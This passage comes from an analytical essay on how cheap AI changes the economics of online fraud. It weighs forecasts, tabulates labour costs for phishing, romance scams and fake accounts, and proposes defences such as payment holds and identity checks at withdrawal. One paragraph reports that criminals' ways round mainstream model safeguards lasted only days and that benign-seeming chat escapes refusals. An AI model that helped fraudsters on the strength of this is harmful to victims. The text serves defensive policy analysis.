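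This view grew out of work that treats criminals as entrepreneurs. In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues ask what a cybercrime needs to get started, what keeps newcomers out, how it can expand, what holds it back, why defenders fail and where growth stops. Criminals have no outside investors, so they must fund expansion from their own profits. Light Blue Touchpaper, a security researchers' blog, compares this to running a "tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall".

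Hughes and colleagues apply the same approach to AI. They argue that administration, cashing out and dealing with customers were harder than programming, which never held most cybercrime back. They found almost no discussion of AI agents doing this harder work. Since January 2026, forum users have often announced software they built with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it.

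**Accounts** are the weakest example of a bottleneck. Phone codes are cheap in many countries, and one SIM card can serve many accounts. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) rejects the premise, arguing that accounts and traffic are cheap and easy to increase, whereas ways of collecting money are scarce and slow to expand. Even so, verification costs limit abuse that earns a few cents at a time. Hughes and colleagues also saw much more discussion of phone farms in 2026, which suggests that spending is moving from content to devices.

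Limited audience attention holds down earnings, as the small audience for AI music on Deezer suggests. Forum users who publish websites for advertising money say their income has fallen since people began asking chatbots instead of searching. Some romance scammers complain that they are losing victims to chatbots that offer companionship. But a producer can reach a foreign audience from anywhere, so scarce attention affects how much misuse occurs more than where it occurs.

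**Trust** is getting cheaper to build but harder to win. In the one-week trial, a model built trust about as well as amateurs did. But forum users say people have become warier of automated messages, and some now charge more when a real woman answers.

Cash-out is the best example, since rival scam groups seem to clash over little else. The month-long romance scam for $100 that uses the cheapest model breaks even if 2.2% of targets pay. Making the model free would lower the break-even rate to 1.4%, while raising the share lost in the cash-out from 30% to 60% would increase it to 3.9%.

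However, scarce cash-out doesn't tie the whole group to one place, because organisers can recruit account holders in the victim's country. The need for protection ties organisers to a place more tightly. Lusthaus (2025) lists programmers, managers, street criminals and protectors among the people behind cybercrime, and AI does little to replace the street criminals or protectors. Personal connections matter too. *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud discussions on the dark-web forum Dread, found that a small group of users who connected the different stages of fraud produced most of the useful material. The same users had introduced AI to these discussions without changing that structure.

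### What each forecast predicts

All three forecasts imply that scripted chat will need fewer workers and that more small frauds will pay. INTERPOL says that fraud using AI is already 4.5 times as profitable as traditional fraud. AI may not account for the whole difference, because the most capable groups may have adopted it first. INTERPOL also expects offending to rise sharply over the next three to five years, mainly because AI is widely available and starting a fraud is easy, according to Zawya's *Financial frauds cost global economy over $442bln in 2025*. The $442 billion in losses is one outside estimate, and INTERPOL warns that such totals are hard to calculate, according to Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*.

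The forecasts differ on who the new fraudsters will be. If the levelling forecast is right, newcomers should appear in rich and poor countries alike, and compounds should stop recruiting chat workers. If the amplifying forecast is right, more newcomers should come from countries such as Pakistan, Kenya and Nigeria, and more of them should defraud people whose language they don't speak. If the bottleneck forecast is right, newcomers should appear near existing networks and weak police forces, and there should be more paid helpers in the countries where victims live.

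Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026) reports that scam compounds have spread to the Middle East, Africa and Latin America. This doesn't settle which forecast is right, because raids in South-East Asia could explain the spread under any of them. The price of a mule account would be more informative. If cheap conversation produces many more victims and ways to cash out are scarce, that price should rise. If it stays near the $15 that some people in Thailand charge, payment channels are easier to expand than the bottleneck forecast assumes.

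The next table compares the main types of fraud and abuse, assuming a worker earns $3 an hour unless a market price is available. A dagger (†) marks an inference, including any figure that depends on an assumed time or price.

| Activity | Labour's share of cost | Cost with a person | Cost with a machine | Main remaining limit | Expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised phishing email | Nearly all† | $1.50† | 5 cents† | Moving money after a click† | More, from many countries† |
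| Short marketplace scam | About half† | 10 cents† | 0.1–1.5 cents | Accounts and collecting payment† | More, for small sums† |
| Month of romance chat | 93%† | $12.60† | 54 cents† | Video calls, final sale, cash-out | New small scams, slower change in compounds† |
| 17-minute support call | 89%† | 85 cents† | 85 cents† | Cash-out† | Software first replaces callers paid over $3 an hour† |
| Fake account with 300 posts | Over 99%† | $132† | 30 cents† | Phone verification† | More, where codes are cheap† |
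| CAPTCHA answer | About half the price in 2010 | 0.1–0.4 cents | Near zero on own computer†, 2.4 cents or more with a commercial model | Other checks on visitors† | Fewer human solvers† |
| Paid survey | Most† | 41 cents† | 5 cents | Keeping an account in good standing | More software on poorly checked sites† |
| Remote job under a false identity | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Address and identity | More, until employers cut pay† |

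### What the forecasts imply for defence

Defenders can make fraud take more time, cost more money or require more proof of identity. The forecasts differ on which of these measures will work, and each measure also burdens honest people.

**Time.** The time honest visitors spend on a CAPTCHA is already worth far more than a hired solver is paid to complete it. If levelling is right, software will make even that payment unnecessary, and tests that take up people's time will mostly burden honest users. Delaying transactions is more promising than adding tests. Scammers can empty a mule account within minutes, so a bank that held the first payment to any new payee for a day would give the victim time to reconsider. Some honest customers' payments would arrive late, but they would not have to do anything extra. A hold would not stop victims from handing gold to a courier.

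A $2 charge for each account would deter someone who needs 10,000 accounts but hardly affect a scammer after one victim's savings. An honest person earning $3 a day would have to work more than five hours to pay it, while the average American would have to work less than four minutes. A refundable deposit would be fairer, though the poorer person would still need the $2 up front.

Safeguards also make AI models harder to use, mostly for fraudsters. Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024, ways round the safeguards on mainstream models usually worked for only days or a week. Forum users turned to downloadable models, but found them slower and much less useful. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) found that models gave only limited practical help with fraud to testers who used no advanced tricks. This result is encouraging for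 requests for fraud instructions, but much less so for friendly conversation, which a model has no reason to refuse. Levelling would also weaken this defence as downloadable models improve.

If cash-out is the bottleneck, it makes sense to check identity when people withdraw money rather than when they sign up. Far fewer people would have to show documents, and readers, shoppers and people who post anonymously would keep their privacy. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* suggests looking for many accounts that send their earnings to the same few destinations, because fraudsters can create new accounts more easily than new ways to collect money. These checks would burden honest people who share a bank account or have no papers, so a platform would need a quick way for them to appeal.

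Checks also depend on whether banks have a reason to make them. Satyam and colleagues cite a US Senate investigation into the three largest banks that own Zelle, a payment service. In 2023 they repaid customers who had been tricked into sending money 12% of the time, and victims of unauthorised payments 38% of the time, down from 62% in 2019. As long as victims bear most of the loss, banks gain little from slowing payments or closing mule accounts. Making banks repay more would change that, but they might respond by turning away new or poor customers who look risky.

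Under the amplifying forecast, people who might commit fraud and poorer victims deserve more attention. Better pay for legal work would leave fraudsters with fewer recruits, which gives platforms another reason to narrow their pay gaps rather than block whole countries. *All the Pieces Matter!* recommends that police concentrate on the few people who connect the stages of fraud, which would spare the many who do its low-paid work.

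Potential victims can use cheap AI too. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports OpenAI's claim that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as others use it to run them. OpenAI can count only the scams it recognises, and one scammer's request may produce messages for hundreds of people. Still, checking a suspicious message costs almost nothing and needs no identity document. If the model works well in the victim's language, this could help most in countries like Indonesia, where scammers have begun to target people who were once hardly worth their time.
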